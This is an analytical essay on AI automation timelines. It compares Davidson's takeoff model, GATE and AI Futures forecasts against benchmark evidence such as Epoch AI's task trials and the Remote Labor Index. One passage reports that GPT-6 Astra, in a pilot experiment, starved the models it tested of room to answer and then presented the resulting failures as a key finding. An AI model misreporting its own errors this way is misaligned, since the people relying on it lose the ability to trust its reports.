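Despite the long distance, GATE's default simulation automates work very quickly. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that it predicts the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. In the same simulation, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, so GATE probably reaches about that share in 2027. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. The simulation reaches full automation in 2034, according to the AI Futures forecasters' earlier comparison of models.

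This happens so fast because GATE has a single planner who knows that full automation is coming and invests in it immediately. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, which is almost a quarter of world output and far more than actual investment. Because long thinking supplies 2.5 orders of magnitude, the largest training run has to grow only about 230-fold to reach the default threshold, and spending on that scale produces this growth within a few years.

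Potlogea and Ho tested whether added obstacles would slow the model down. They assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. First-year investment fell only to about 15 percent of world output. They then also assumed that workers could not move to other tasks, and the modeled economy was still growing 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

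Epoch AI's announcement post for the model, *GATE* (2025), reports that even with modest returns to research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Epoch AI does not treat any of these results as forecasts. It recommends using the model to study the general dynamics of automation, and lists the full requirement and the gap fraction among the settings that matter most.

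If the requirement for full automation stayed the same, an early 20 percent point would probably bring full automation forward by less in GATE than in Davidson's model. AI in GATE does not directly take over AI research. It increases output, which pays for more research and more chips, and the planner invests heavily even before AI has automated much.

### Evidence for one reading or the other

An early 20 percent point alone gives little reason to attribute the whole error to one input. Davidson thought gaps from one to eight OOMs were plausible, and GATE's range for the full requirement, 1e33 to 1e41, is about as wide. If the two inputs are equally uncertain, each should account for half of the error. With fast algorithmic progress, the full requirement would fall to about 1e34 and the gap would grow to 5.8 OOMs, which would take until late 2030 to close at 12x growth a year. With slow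 progress and 2.5x growth a year, the gap would be 6.7 OOMs and full automation would come in 2042. Neither date includes any extra speed-up from AI's help.

Narrowing the gap as well as lowering the full requirement, as Davidson did, would bring full automation even closer. But he narrowed the gap mainly to leave room for the weak AI of the time, and that reason no longer applies if the 20 percent point is already known to be low.

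It would help to know which tasks make up the first 20 percent. If they are mostly tasks that suit AI unusually well, as GPT-5's gains in coding and search suggest, the remaining tasks could be as hard as Davidson thought. If AI does almost as well at work that offers few examples and slow feedback, such as running a project, it is more likely that he overestimated what full automation requires.

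AI can do increasingly long software tasks, which is evidence for a lower estimate of the training compute that full automation requires. The high estimates in Cotra's report, such as 1e38, assume that AI must learn from very long training episodes, but so far training compute has not risen in proportion to task length. If that also holds for long tasks outside software, the main argument for a requirement as high as 1e38 fails, and 1e36 also looks less likely.

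The two readings also differ in how soon AI should be able to do half of all cognitive work. With Davidson's formula and 12x growth, AI reaches that point in early 2027 if the gap is four OOMs and in mid-2028 if full automation takes 1e36. The critic's formula puts the 50 percent point close to the full requirement, which moves the mid-2028 date to 2030. Slow progress towards 50 percent would therefore be evidence for the wider gap, unless AI had not really reached 20 percent in 2025.

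## What if the 20 percent point comes years later, or today's share is smaller?

If the gap and the growth rate stay the same, each year's delay in reaching 20 percent delays full automation by a year. A four-OOM gap takes 3.7 years to cross at 12x growth per year. Reaching 20 percent in mid-2025 would then lead to full automation in early 2029, and reaching it in mid-2028 would lead to full automation in early 2032.

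Keeping the gap between 20 percent and full automation fixed assumes that the hardest tasks are also harder than expected. If effective compute grows 12x a year, a three-year delay means that reaching 20 percent takes 3.2 orders of magnitude more of it than expected, and the requirement for full automation rises by the same amount. If that requirement stays at 1e36 instead, the delay narrows the gap, and full automation comes later only because AI helps less along the way.

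If the gap in effective compute between 20 percent and full automation is fixed, a delay in reaching 20 percent can delay full automation by even longer, because effective compute may be growing more slowly by then.

### Less room to concentrate the world's chips

A developer can enlarge its biggest training run without waiting for new factories by using a larger share of existing chips. Drew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated for Davidson that the world's stand-alone graphics chips could do about 2e28 FLOP if they ran non-stop for a year, or about 2e29 if weaker processors, such as those in phones, were included. Davidson thought one run could use at most a tenth of this, for example 30 percent of the world's chips for four months. That put the ceiling at 2e27 to 2e28 FLOP, or 3 to 4 orders of magnitude above the largest run of 2022.

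He expected this room to shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030, because spending on the largest run would rise about 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion, while worldwide spending on such chips would rise only about fivefold. Developers have used a good part of the room he saw in 2022, since the largest known run is now about 170 times the size of PaLM's. How much remains is unclear, because chip production has also raised the limit on run size.

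The gap takes longer to cross if the share has less room to rise. Davidson's simplest estimate, about 7.5 years for four orders of magnitude (OOMs), assumes the share can rise by only one OOM. If it can rise by three, it can keep rising throughout the crossing, which then takes 5.7 years. By these estimates, having room for one OOM instead of three adds less than two years.

The crossing could shorten further if developers can raise their share quickly. *Takeoff speeds report* says they could conceivably gain two OOMs in a year, perhaps because one company buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or from TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. With three OOMs of room, the crossing would then take 2.5 years, five years less than with one OOM. The report draws the odd conclusion that scaling up training runs early, while AI is still weak, would prevent a sudden jump later. It does not recommend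 doing so, partly because bigger runs might attract investment and bring powerful AI sooner.

Davidson's default settings already assume a late start, with AI reaching the 20 percent point in the 2030s, when he expected most of the room to scale up to be gone. If AI reached 20 percent in 2025, it probably had more room than the default allows.

### A slowdown in 2030

Limits on spending, construction and data could slow growth much more than the lost room does. The table illustrates this by assuming that effective compute grows 12x a year until the start of 2030 and 2.5x a year afterwards, and that the gap is four orders of magnitude.

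| 20 percent point | Full automation | Delay compared with a mid-2025 start |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | early 2029 | none |
| Mid-2026 | mid-2030 | 1.4 years |
| Mid-2027 | early 2033 | 4.1 years |
| Mid-2028 | end of 2035 | 6.8 years |
| Mid-2029 | late 2038 | 9.5 years |
| Mid-2030 | mid-2040 | 11.3 years |

A five-year delay in the 20 percent point delays full automation by eleven years. If AI reaches 20 percent before about April 2026, it reaches full automation before growth slows. From then until 2030, each further year of delay pushes full automation back 2.7 years, because one year of 12x growth makes as much progress as 2.7 years of 2.5x growth. From 2030 on, each year of delay again pushes it back one year.

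The size of the effect depends on how sharply growth slows. If growth fell only to 4.5x, as it might if spending stopped rising but chips and algorithms kept improving, a mid-2030 start would lead to full automation in 2036, about seven years after the early start.

### What a late start has in its favour

By 2030, AI may be doing much more of the research that improves AI. In Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis, the median time from 20 percent to full automation is 2.9 years for the whole economy but 4.3 years for AI research. The time is longer for research mainly because AI often reaches 20 percent of research well before it reaches 20 percent of work in general.

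For reaching 20 percent in mid-2030 to delay full automation by only five years instead of eleven, AI would have to make progress about 2.7 times as fast as it would be with 2.5x growth alone. That is close to the average speed-up of 2.5x in Davidson's simulation. But AI would also speed up progress after an early start. If it made going from 20 percent to full automation 2.5 times as fast in both cases, the two finishing dates would still be about seven and a half years apart.

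So a late start catches up only if it gets more help than an early one, and there is some reason to think it would. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) bases its forecast of about 2032 on assumptions it calls conservative. For example, AI in the model gets ever closer to automating all of the research but never does. By the formula in Davidson's model, automating 99 percent of research tasks would multiply research output at least a hundredfold, given enough computing power for the experiments. If AI reached 20 percent of general cognitive work only in 2032, and METR's forecast was right, ten years of growth at 2.5x would poorly describe what came next.

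The size of this head start depends on why AI reaches the 20 percent point late. It could be large if AI is good at programming and experiments but struggles with jobs that depend on knowing a particular workplace or customer. If AI is unreliable at long projects of every kind, including research, there is no head start.

A late start could also benefit from faster improvement in chips. Davidson estimated that each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles, the FLOP a dollar buys doubles about five times. If growth in annual spending suddenly rose from 5 percent to 17 percent, cumulative spending would still take about eight years to reach 10 percent annual growth. FLOP per dollar would then double about every 16 months, compared with about every two and a half years at 5 percent growth. If investors have already been spending heavily on chip research for years when AI reaches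 20 percent, developers get this faster improvement from the start.

There would also be more chips. If the world's AI computing power kept tripling every year, it would be about 240 times as great in mid-2030 as in mid-2025. Once AI was capable enough, a shortage of copies of it would then be much less likely to delay automation.

### If AI could do only 5 percent, or 1 percent

The 20 percent point may also be later than it seems because people have overestimated what AI can do now. The table shows how much later full automation would come if AI's true share in mid-2025 was below 20 percent. The gap from 20 percent to full automation is still four orders of magnitude, and the last column uses the slowdown from the previous illustration.

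| True share in mid-2025 | Extra OOMs | Extra years at 12x | Extra years at 2.5x | Extra years if 12x falls to 2.5x in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 1.43 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 1%, using the model's curve | 1.89 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 1%, if going from 1% to 20% takes 4 OOMs | 4.00 | 3.7 | 10.1 | 8.7 |

Mistaking 5 percent for 20 changes the forecast fairly little while growth is fast. At 12x a year, AI that could do 5 percent of cognitive work in mid-2025 would reach 20 percent around October 2026, and full automation would move from early 2029 to mid-2030.

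Mistaking 1 percent for 20 makes the forecast far more wrong if, as Davidson expected, going from 1 to 20 percent takes at least as many orders of magnitude as going from 20 to 100. If each takes four, full automation comes 3.7 years later than forecast at 12x annual growth and ten years later at 2.5x.

Davidson made the distance from 1 to 20 percent shorter than the distance from 20 to 100 percent so that users could try low compute requirements without contradicting his estimate of AI's current share. *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of full automation requiring 1e30, with a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) that puts 20 percent at 1e26. If the distance from 1 to 20 percent were also four OOMs, AI would have reached 1 percent at about 1e22. Developers had already trained models with hundreds of times as much compute, yet Davidson still put AI's share below 1 percent.

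The contradiction disappears if AI could do about 1 percent of cognitive work in mid-2025. The requirement for full automation would then be eight OOMs above a 1e26 run of that year, which puts it between 4e34 and 2.4e36, depending on how fast algorithms had improved. That range includes Davidson's original 1e36. So anyone who accepts the 1 percent figure and shares Davidson's view of the early tasks has little reason to change Davidson's estimate.

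A lower share also undermines any estimate of the gap that relies on progress since GPT-4. On the model's curve, going from less than 1 percent to 5 percent covers only about a seventh of the distance from 20 to 100 percent, or slightly less. If that took the 2.3 to 2.7 OOMs that separate GPT-4 from the models of late 2025, the gap would have to be 16 to 24 OOMs, far more than Davidson thought plausible. More likely, the curve would be placing the first few percent too close together, and slow progress there would be weak evidence of the distance from 20 to 100 percent.

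### The default model reaches 1 percent around 2029

With the default settings in Epoch AI's interactive version of the Full Takeoff Model, AI can do 1 percent of cognitive work around 2029 and 20 percent about seven years later, with full automation four years after that. Anyone who thinks AI could do more than 1 percent by December 2026 therefore disagrees with the defaults, even if they find 20 percent far too high.

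The smallest correction is to shift the whole schedule earlier. If AI reached 1 percent at the end of 2026 and the later milestones kept their default spacing, full automation would come in about 2037 or 2038. But that keeps the default's slow growth, which may be why its schedule was late. The next table keeps the default requirements and changes only the growth rate, starting from a run of 1e26 physical FLOP in mid-2025.

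| Share of cognitive tasks | Interactive default | 12x growth, fast algorithms | 6.6x growth, slow algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2029 | early 2027 | late 2029 |
| 20% | about 2036 | late 2028 | early 2032 |
| 100% | about 2040 | mid-2032 | late 2036 |

The default dates include AI's help with research and the option of longer thinking at run time. The other two columns leave both out, so their dates are probably too late for the given growth rates.

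If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, faster growth explains most of the disagreement about when AI could do 1 percent of cognitive work. Even if full automation requires 1e36 FLOP, AI would reach 1 percent in early 2027 and 5 percent by the middle of that year. Someone who puts today's share at 1 percent, or even 5, could leave Davidson's requirements almost unchanged and still expect full automation in the early 2030s. A share of 20 percent in mid-2025 is harder to reconcile with those requirements, because AI was still 3.6 orders of magnitude short of the default requirement for 20 percent.

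If algorithmic progress is slow, AI reaches 1 percent of cognitive work no earlier than in the default scenario, even with faster growth in physical compute. A higher share today therefore means that at least the easiest tasks take less compute than Davidson assumed.

His Monte Carlo analysis redrew inputs that put the AI of 2023 above 1 percent. A forecaster who is confident that AI has since passed 1 percent should also redraw inputs that leave it below that level at the end of 2026. The default settings would fail this check. So would many of the simulations that combine a high requirement with slow growth, and those simulations give the latest dates for full automation.

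## If 20 percent was reached by 2025, what should be visible by the end of 2026?

If AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work in mid-2025, it should be able to do about 30 to 47 percent by early December 2026, depending on how fast effective compute grows. In the Full Takeoff Model, a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) puts the 50 percent point 1.71 OOMs above the 20 percent point, so each OOM in between adds 17.5 percentage points. Over those 1.43 years, effective compute rises by 0.57 OOMs if it grows 2.5x a year, which adds 10 points, and by 1.54 OOMs if it grows 12x a year, which adds 27.

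If AI reached 20 percent at the start of 2024, that leaves 2.93 years for further progress, or 3.16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) at 12x a year. The first 1.71 OOMs take AI to 50 percent. The model's curve is steeper after that, so the remaining 1.45 OOMs add 21.9 percentage points per OOM, which brings AI to about 82 percent.

The table gives the implied share for December 2026 under several combinations.

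| 20 percent point | 12x growth, 4-OOM gap | 2.5x growth, 4-OOM gap | 12x growth, 8-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 82% | 40% | 48% |
| Mid-2025 | 47% | 30% | 34% |
| Mid-2026 | 28% | 23% | 24% |

The shares would be even higher if all of AI has been improving twice as fast since October 2025, as METR found for Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks. In that case, if AI could do 20 percent of cognitive work in mid-2025, it would be able to do nearly 75 percent by now.

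At Davidson's rate of about $500 billion a year for each percentage point, 47 percent amounts to more than $23 trillion of work a year. The best available check on these claims comes from groups that have given AI complete pieces of paid work and asked people to judge the results.

### Complete pieces of work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

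The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Because of mistakes like this, a score of 65 percent doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job. The remaining third may be the hard part, and a person still has to find what the AI missed or got wrong.

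Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. That standard is probably stricter than Davidson's test, because a task can be profitable to automate before AI matches a good employee.

The zero also partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Counting that task gives one success in 12. If the 12 tasks were a random sample of cognitive work, an AI that could do 20 percent of such work would pass at most one about 27 percent of the time. The chance would be about 9 percent for an AI that could do 30 percent of the work, and below 1 percent for one that could do 47 percent.

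The tasks are not a random sample because they come from one research organisation, and some are whole projects rather than the small tasks Davidson had in mind. So the calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but it shows that even a dozen tasks can count against a share near one half.

The Remote Labor Index has many more tasks from a wider range of trades, with 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The data company Scale AI developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, and it puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good.

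The best score at launch was 2.5 percent. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores as 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects. The latest scores date from July, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best score today is probably higher.

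From October 2025 to July 2026, the best score rose by 13 points. If the score measured the share of all cognitive work, Davidson's curve with a gap of four orders of magnitude and 12x growth would have taken it from 2.5 percent to only about 10 percent. Some of the rise came from a better set-up, in which each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. But a rise this fast is hard to reconcile with growth of 2.5x a year, even if the level is low.

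### Whole projects, parts and costs

A score for finished projects can understate the share of tasks AI could do. Suppose a project has five parts, AI can do each one 70 percent of the time, and the project fails if any part does. AI would then complete 17 percent of projects, close to Fable 5's score. Davidson's 20 percent can be made up of such parts from many jobs, as long as a firm can profitably separate them from the rest of the work.

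The choice of projects also lowers the score. Many of them require an agent to operate graphical software, which the Center for AI Safety describes as one of current agents' weakest skills. Work from an accounts department or a call centre would give a different result.

Other features of the index make AI look better than it would in a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a digital profession. Someone has already found the client, settled what the client wants and collected the files.

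The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, counting the failures, while the average project in the index is worth about $600. Actual spending was lower, because most projects finished within the limit. But the $950 leaves out the cost of checking the work. An automated judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did, and one of GPT-5.5's deliverables included an attractive picture of a bathroom that wasn't made from the 3D model it was supposed to show. A client who can't tell in advance which projects suit AI might lose money by trying it on all of them, and unprofitable work doesn't count under Davidson's definition.

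Davidson's definition also allows a year of engineering, which none of these tests provides. If Epoch AI spent a year building tools and instructions around one of its 11 tasks, it might get a system it would trust. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index took far less effort and still improved the results. The tests show roughly what AI can do with modest preparation, so the share of cognitive work it could *readily* do should be somewhat higher.

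### Success rates and shares of work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that seems to point to a higher share. It started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. The July version covers 6,648 tasks (the March version referred to more than 11,000), with up to two written examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

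A rating of 7 means that a manager could use the answer without edits, but it only just meets the requirements. The models reached that level 60 percent of the time, ranging from 49.8 percent for legal work to 69 percent for the text-based side of installation and repair. They matched an average worker 49.7 percent of the time and outperformed one 27 percent of the time. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

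Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that Mertens warns against reading the last figure as the share of text-based work that AI could have taken over in 2025. The models received all the information they needed, but in a real workplace that information may be incomplete, hard to gather or subject to regulation. The March version of the study also mentions sampling problems and "last mile" costs, the expense of getting a system that mostly works to do the job in a particular firm.

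We also can't infer from a 70 percent success rate how much work a firm could hand over to AI. The rate could mean that AI always succeeds at 70 percent of tasks and always fails at the rest, in which case the firm could hand over that 70 percent. Or it could mean that AI succeeds seven times out of ten at every task, in which case someone has to check everything and the firm may not be able to hand over any of it. Mertens and colleagues found broadly similar success rates across most kinds of work, and the rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take ten times as long. A model could still be reliable at some tasks within each occupation, but their results don't show a large block of work where AI hardly ever fails.

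The same study estimates that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, cutting failures on these tasks from 30 percent to 5 percent would take until about 2032. People make mistakes too, so a firm may not need to wait that long, especially where checking is quick.

The study is therefore consistent with a wide range of shares. If text-based tasks like these made up half of all cognitive work and AI could take over 70 percent of them, AI's share in 2025 would have been 35 percent. If firms need 95 percent reliability and AI is about equally reliable at everything, the share would have been close to zero. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so it tests where AI stood around the supposed 20 percent point and provides little evidence about progress since.

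### The 14 percent estimate

Another figure sometimes cited for how much AI has already automated comes from *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025). They suggest that about 14 percent of "intelligence" tasks, meaning work that people can do remotely, had been automated by 2018, and somewhat more by 2025. They used this estimate as a rough starting point for a simulation of how automation affects wages.

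They start with the decline in routine jobs from 49 percent of cognitive jobs in 1976–1989 to about 35 percent in 2018. Explicitly for the sake of argument, they assume that information and communication technology caused the whole drop, and they treat those 14 percentage points as the share of work it automated.

Even on that assumption, the drop in the share isn't enough to work out how many jobs disappeared. Take 100 cognitive jobs, of which 49 are routine. If the other 51 stay as they are, the routine share falls to 35 percent when about 22 routine jobs disappear. If non-routine jobs instead grow from 51 to 91, the share falls to 35 percent with no routine jobs lost.

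The 14 percent estimate has almost no bearing on the 20 percent point. It mostly reflects databases, spreadsheets and other software that came before modern AI. Davidson's scale weights work by pay in 2020, so work that computers had completely taken over by 2018 counts for nothing. Adding progress since 2018 to the 14 percent to argue that AI must be near 20 by now would mix two different measures.

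### How long can slow adoption explain low use?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and 70 percent used generative AI in at least one business function, but the share that had deployed AI agents was in single digits for nearly every function. Studies report productivity gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support and 26 percent in software development. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent from its 2024 level, and a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. Overall employment figures did not yet show large job losses.

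None of this looks like an economy in which AI does 47 percent of cognitive work, or even 20. But the claim is about what AI could readily do. Davidson thought deployment would take about ten years to go from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 95, an average of 7.5 points a year. Even if firms had started from zero in mid-2025 and kept up that pace from the first day, they would have automated only about 11 percent of cognitive work by now. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, so a much lower figure would not be surprising.

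This defence is reasonable for the economy as a whole. It works less well for the organisations keenest to use AI, because "readily" means within a year. By December 2026, a determined firm should have been able to hand over whatever AI could readily do in December 2025. Assuming a four-OOM gap and 12x growth, that is about 28 percent of cognitive work if the 20 percent point was in mid-2025, and 58 percent if it was at the start of 2024.

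Firms will differ from those averages, and a software company should be able to automate more than a hospital. Some firms have few regulators, strong competitors and staff who like new tools. If AI could readily have done 58 percent of cognitive work a year ago, at least a few of these firms should by now be running with less than half the human cognitive labour they would otherwise need. Epoch AI is a small organisation whose staff study AI for a living, but so far it has only partly automated the making of basic charts.

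A defender of the early date could answer that even keen firms have a good reason to wait. Spending a year adapting the business to one model makes little sense if a better one, which needs less adapting, will arrive in six months. The work would still be readily automatable, because the firm could automate it and chooses not to. This argument is partly right, but it can't explain why all firms would wait for long. A firm that waits gives its competitors a year of lower costs, and a start-up has no old way of working to protect.

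The defence therefore works only until roughly a certain date, which differs between the placements. If AI can readily do 47 percent of cognitive work today, determined firms should be able to hand over about that much by the end of 2027. If several firms in competitive, lightly regulated industries have tried by then and none has come close, a ten-year average for the whole economy would not explain their failure, and the combination of a mid-2025 date, a four-OOM gap and 12x growth would be very hard to maintain. If several have succeeded, low use elsewhere would hardly matter.

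Failed attempts to use AI are better evidence than low use, because they show that the obstacle was not a lack of interest. They can still be hard to interpret. If a bank gives up on AI because its customer records are a mess, the failure is partly due to the records, but it also shows that AI can't readily take over the work, at least not within a year.

### Which placements fit

If AI could do 20 percent of cognitive work at the start of 2024, 12x growth implies that it could now readily do about four-fifths. This fits the evidence badly. The best AI system tested in July failed at more than four-fifths of ordinary freelance projects, and in November no model did any of Epoch AI's tasks to the standard of its staff. Allowing for a year of engineering, for work that AI does in parts and for newer models narrows the difference, but probably not by enough to make the estimate fit.

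The 47 percent implied by a mid-2025 date is less far off, and some informed people would find it plausible. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest Claude model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. If he is right, AI's share could be 47 percent or more. But he adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many, and that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. On balance, the tests suggest that 47 percent is too high, though a different mix of work could change that.

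A current share between 5 and 30 percent seems to fit best. A share near 30 percent is compatible with AI having reached 20 percent in mid-2026, or in mid-2025 if growth has been slow or the gap is wide. Assuming a gap of four orders of magnitude and 12x growth, AI would be at about 22 percent now if it could do only 5 percent in mid-2025. If it can do only 5 percent today, it will reach 20 percent around spring 2028 on the same assumptions.

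Davidson's default settings also look doubtful, because they imply that AI can't do even 1 percent of cognitive work until about 2029. An AI system that completes 38 of 240 paid projects has probably passed 1 percent already, unless most of its successes cost too much to count toward that share.

All of this is weak evidence, because none of the tests weights tasks by pay across the economy or shows whether there are enough chips to replace the people who do the work. Someone who thinks the true share is 40 percent could explain every result above fairly easily.

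But the tests count more against some forecasts than others. If AI reached 20 percent in mid-2025, 12x growth and a four-OOM gap give full automation in 2029, but they also imply that the share is already 47 percent. Widening the gap to eight OOMs lowers today's share to a more believable 34 percent and delays full automation to late 2032. Keeping the four-OOM gap but slowing growth to 2.5x lowers the share to 30 percent and delays full automation to 2035, though such slow growth is hard to reconcile with how quickly AI has improved on the Remote Labor Index. With 12x growth and a four-OOM gap, moving the 20 percent point to mid-2026 lowers today's share to 28 percent and delays full automation only until early 2030.

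## Which forecasters moved their dates because of how AI was being used?

Few forecasters have changed their dates mainly because of how much people use AI or what they pay for it. Most of the large changes since 2023 came from test results, faster growth in computing power, or mistakes that forecasters found in their own models. Sales figures and programmers' reports of how much AI helps them have had less influence, though their influence grew in 2026.

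### Davidson's argument from sales

In 2023, Davidson judged that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, because the AI market was worth at most about $100 billion a year. This affected his dates only indirectly, by ruling out very low compute requirements. If AI had already been close to automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks, its revenue should have been far higher.

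Davidson thought the value of AI products was doubling about every two years. At that rate, sales would grow from $100 billion to $10 trillion, his value for 20 percent of tasks, in 6.6 doublings, or by about 2036. The default settings of his interactive model also reach 20 percent then, but the match is partly luck, since starting from $10 billion, the low end of the market estimates, gives 2043.

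Sales measure what customers pay, which may be much less than the wages they save. If AI did 1 percent of cognitive work, worth $500 billion, at a tenth of the cost, sales would be only $50 billion, well within the estimates for 2023. Sales also exclude work that AI could do but nobody has yet given it. In Davidson's defence, firms should be quick to buy software that does $500 billion of work for $50 billion, so sales can't stay low for long if AI can do the work. Sales did soon grow fast, but the models were improving too, so the growth doesn't prove that firms had been underusing the AI of 2023.

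### A 2025 rerun of Davidson's model

In early 2025, another forecaster put newer inputs into the Full Takeoff Model and moved the forecast date for full economic automation from 2040 to around 2030. This is the closest thing to a direct update of Davidson's forecast, but most of its evidence came from training trends and tests rather than from companies using AI.

Faster growth accounted for about half of the change and by itself moved the forecast for full automation up to late 2034. The forecaster replaced the model's 2.5x annual growth in effective compute with the 12x that Epoch AI's data implied. To get algorithmic progress of about 3x a year, the forecaster raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4x a year and kept Davidson's returns of 1.25 (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

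The rest came from an estimate that the models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks, with a best guess of 2.5 percent. In METR's tests, the best models of the time scored about as well on research engineering problems as people did in four hours, at about a tenth of the cost, though people improved more when given extra time. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI disagreed about dates but expected early automation to come through programming.

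The forecaster also checked the estimate against what people would pay. If AI did 1 percent of the work of a researcher earning $500,000 a year, the researcher might pay about $500 a month for it. The forecaster guessed the true figure was higher.

To turn this share into a date, the forecaster put the models of late 2024 at about 1e27 effective FLOP, relative to 2022 algorithms. On Davidson's curve, full automation takes roughly six orders of magnitude more compute than 1 percent automation. Starting from 2.5 percent, full automation therefore takes about 2e32 FLOP instead of 1e36. That change alone gives a full automation date of 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028. The headline date of around 2030 also allows for less favourable scenarios.

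| Scenario | Share of AI research tasks in 2024 | Distance from 1 to 100 percent | Growth in effective compute | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOMs | no slowdown | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOMs | slows modestly | 2027 or 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOMs | slows sharply | about 2035 |

The estimated share in 2024 has only a small effect on the date. Lowering it from 2.5 to 1 percent raises the full requirement from 2e32 to 5e32, a delay of about four months at 12x annual growth. Widening the distance from six to eight orders of magnitude adds nearly two years at the same rate, and evidence about a few percent of research tasks can't establish how wide that distance is.

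The update also uses the automated share of AI research to estimate when all work will be fully automated, although Davidson expected research to be automated first. The forecaster acknowledged that research is automated one to two years before other work in the model, but replied that the scenarios also leave out AI's early help with research, which partly offsets the error.

A reader objected that data centres would cost more than the update assumed, and the forecaster agreed. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. If one training run takes only about 5 percent of a company's computing budget, the update may be right about the cost of the run but badly understate how much money the company needs.

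With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the aggressive scenario has failed. The central scenario, in which AI can do at least 20 percent of AI research by the end of this year, is harder to judge. METR's main estimate for Anthropic implies a speed-up of about 1.8x from AI. By the formula in Davidson's model, AI would need to do between 18 and 44 percent of research tasks to produce that. The central scenario may therefore be on schedule, at least at Anthropic, but the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.1x, implies less than 10 percent.

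### Forecasts based on coding

AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on progress in programming rather than on a share of all cognitive tasks. Its December 2025 model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters extrapolate METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, then guess how long the tasks must be before a company no longer needs programmers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that such trends are now better evidence than comparisons with the human brain, which Davidson used to estimate the requirement for full automation.

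An automated coder is a much narrower goal than full automation. A company could do without programmers while its lawyers and salespeople still did most of their work, and even its AI researchers might have to decide which experiments to run. The project's nearest equivalent to full automation is AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. This is stricter than Davidson's definition in one respect, because AI could replace most workers without matching the best, but looser in another, because it doesn't require enough chips to replace everyone.

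The table gives the median dates of two AI Futures Project forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The April 2025 and January 2026 figures for expert-level AI come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Those for April 2026 are approximate.

| Milestone and date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, around January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
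| Automated coder, April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
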